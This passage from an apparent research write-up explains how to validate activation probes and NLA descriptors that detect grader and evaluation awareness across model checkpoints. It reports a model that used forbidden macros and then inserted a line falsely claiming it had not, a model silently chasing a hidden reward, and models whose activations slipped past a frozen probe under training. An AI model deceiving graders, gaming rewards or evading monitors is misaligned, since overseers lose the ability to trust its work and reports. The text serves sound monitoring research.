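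The threshold also doesn't carry over between kinds of text. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original collection, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in another. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold set to give 5% false alarms on one kind of harmless text gave more than 5% on another. They recommend setting the threshold on harmless text of the same kind the probe will be used on.

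### Grader awareness in a version of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic reports that grader awareness rose during the training of a version of Claude Mythos 5. This is a comparison across model versions, because each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) is a slightly different model.

In an earlier example of the state, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to the program declaring that it had not. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model never mentioned misleading a grader in what it wrote.

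Some evidence also connects such descriptions to behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that showed a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, turned the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The result makes the NLA more credible as a detector of this kind of state, but it comes from one artificial prompt in one model, so it doesn't establish the NLA's error rates over a training run.

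The strength of the Mythos 5 finding depends partly on which checkpoint the NLA was trained on. Suppose researchers trained it on a late checkpoint and applied it to earlier ones, with a true prevalence of 20% and a false positive rate of 1% throughout. If the NLA's sensitivity was 40% on the earliest checkpoint and 80% on the latest, the flagged rate would rise from 8.8% to 16.8% even though the state had not become more common. If they instead trained it on an early checkpoint, drift would more likely have lowered its sensitivity on later ones, and the true rise would be larger than the observed one. In either case, a rising false positive rate could also increase the flagged rate.

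The transcripts may have changed too. During training, a model can start to write longer answers or say more about test cases, and either change could give a detector more chances to raise false alarms.

Anthropic's probes for grading generally agreed with the NLA, but this agreement is weaker evidence for the rise than for the state itself. Both instruments read the same activations, so their errors can drift together, and both can react to the same change in the text.

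A rise is plausible, since this training rewards a model for whatever its grader scores highly. To test for one, we could have every checkpoint read the same transcripts. If the flagged rate still rose, changes in the model's writing could not fully explain the rise. Refitting the detector at each checkpoint would then help separate a change in the state from a change in how the model represents it.

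### Re-validating the probe for each version

The same idea works for finished models. An anchor set is a fixed collection of labelled transcripts that we run through every version:

1. Choose the anchor transcripts before looking at the new version. Include known positives, ordinary negatives and near misses, such as user requests in exam format and conversations about designing evaluations. Set aside one part for fitting probes and thresholds and keep the rest for measuring errors.
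2. Have each version read the anchor transcripts as they stand, without writing new responses. Apply the original probe with its original threshold, and measure its sensitivity and false positive rate again.
3. Fit a new probe to the new version's activations on the first part, set its threshold there, and measure its errors on the rest.
4. Run both probes on the new version's own transcripts, correct each flagged rate with that probe's new error rates, and report both results next to the uncorrected figures.

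In the earlier example, the frozen probe still flagged 8.9% of transcripts after the update, but the anchor set would show that its sensitivity had fallen to 60%, so the corrected prevalence is 13.4%. If a refitted probe with 78% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate flags 11.3%, its corrected estimate is also 13.4%, and we can be more confident that the state has become more common.

A frozen probe can become less accurate as the model changes, while a refitted probe can learn some other difference between the anchor transcripts, such as their format, and so measure different things in different versions. If their corrected estimates differ by more than sampling error, at least one set of error rates doesn't apply to the new transcripts, and we should report the range between the estimates. A label-free map like those of Duan and Dingeto provides a third estimate when labels are scarce,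 but its threshold needs the same check.

We need many negatives to detect a change in the false positive rate. When the prevalence is 1%, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 2% increases the flagged rate by as much as if the state had become more than twice as common. With 300 negatives per condition, the standard error of the measured rise would be about one percentage point, so we could easily miss it. With 3,000, it would be 0.3 points.

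Measuring the errors separately for each version also makes the estimated difference less precise. In the comparison between flagged rates of 5% and 9%, one shared set of error rates gave a difference of 5.1 points, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 6.2. With a separate validation set of the same size for each condition, the interval would run from 2.7 to 7.6. Using the same anchor transcripts for both versions recovers some of the lost precision, because a probe tends to make the same errors on the same text. The narrower interval is justified only if the error rates are equal, which we can't know without measuring them.

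Developers should also keep the measuring probe out of training, because training a model against a probe can make the probe's measurements unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models' activations moved past a frozen probe's boundary during such training, but the unwanted behaviour remained.

The labels remain the weakest part of this procedure. When a state depends on the model, a transcript that was positive for one version may not be positive for the next, so someone has to relabel the anchors. For evaluation awareness, the best available positives are probably prompts that tell the model outright that it is being tested. A probe that starts to miss these has almost certainly drifted, but it may also have become worse at detecting faint, unstated suspicions even if it still catches every such prompt.
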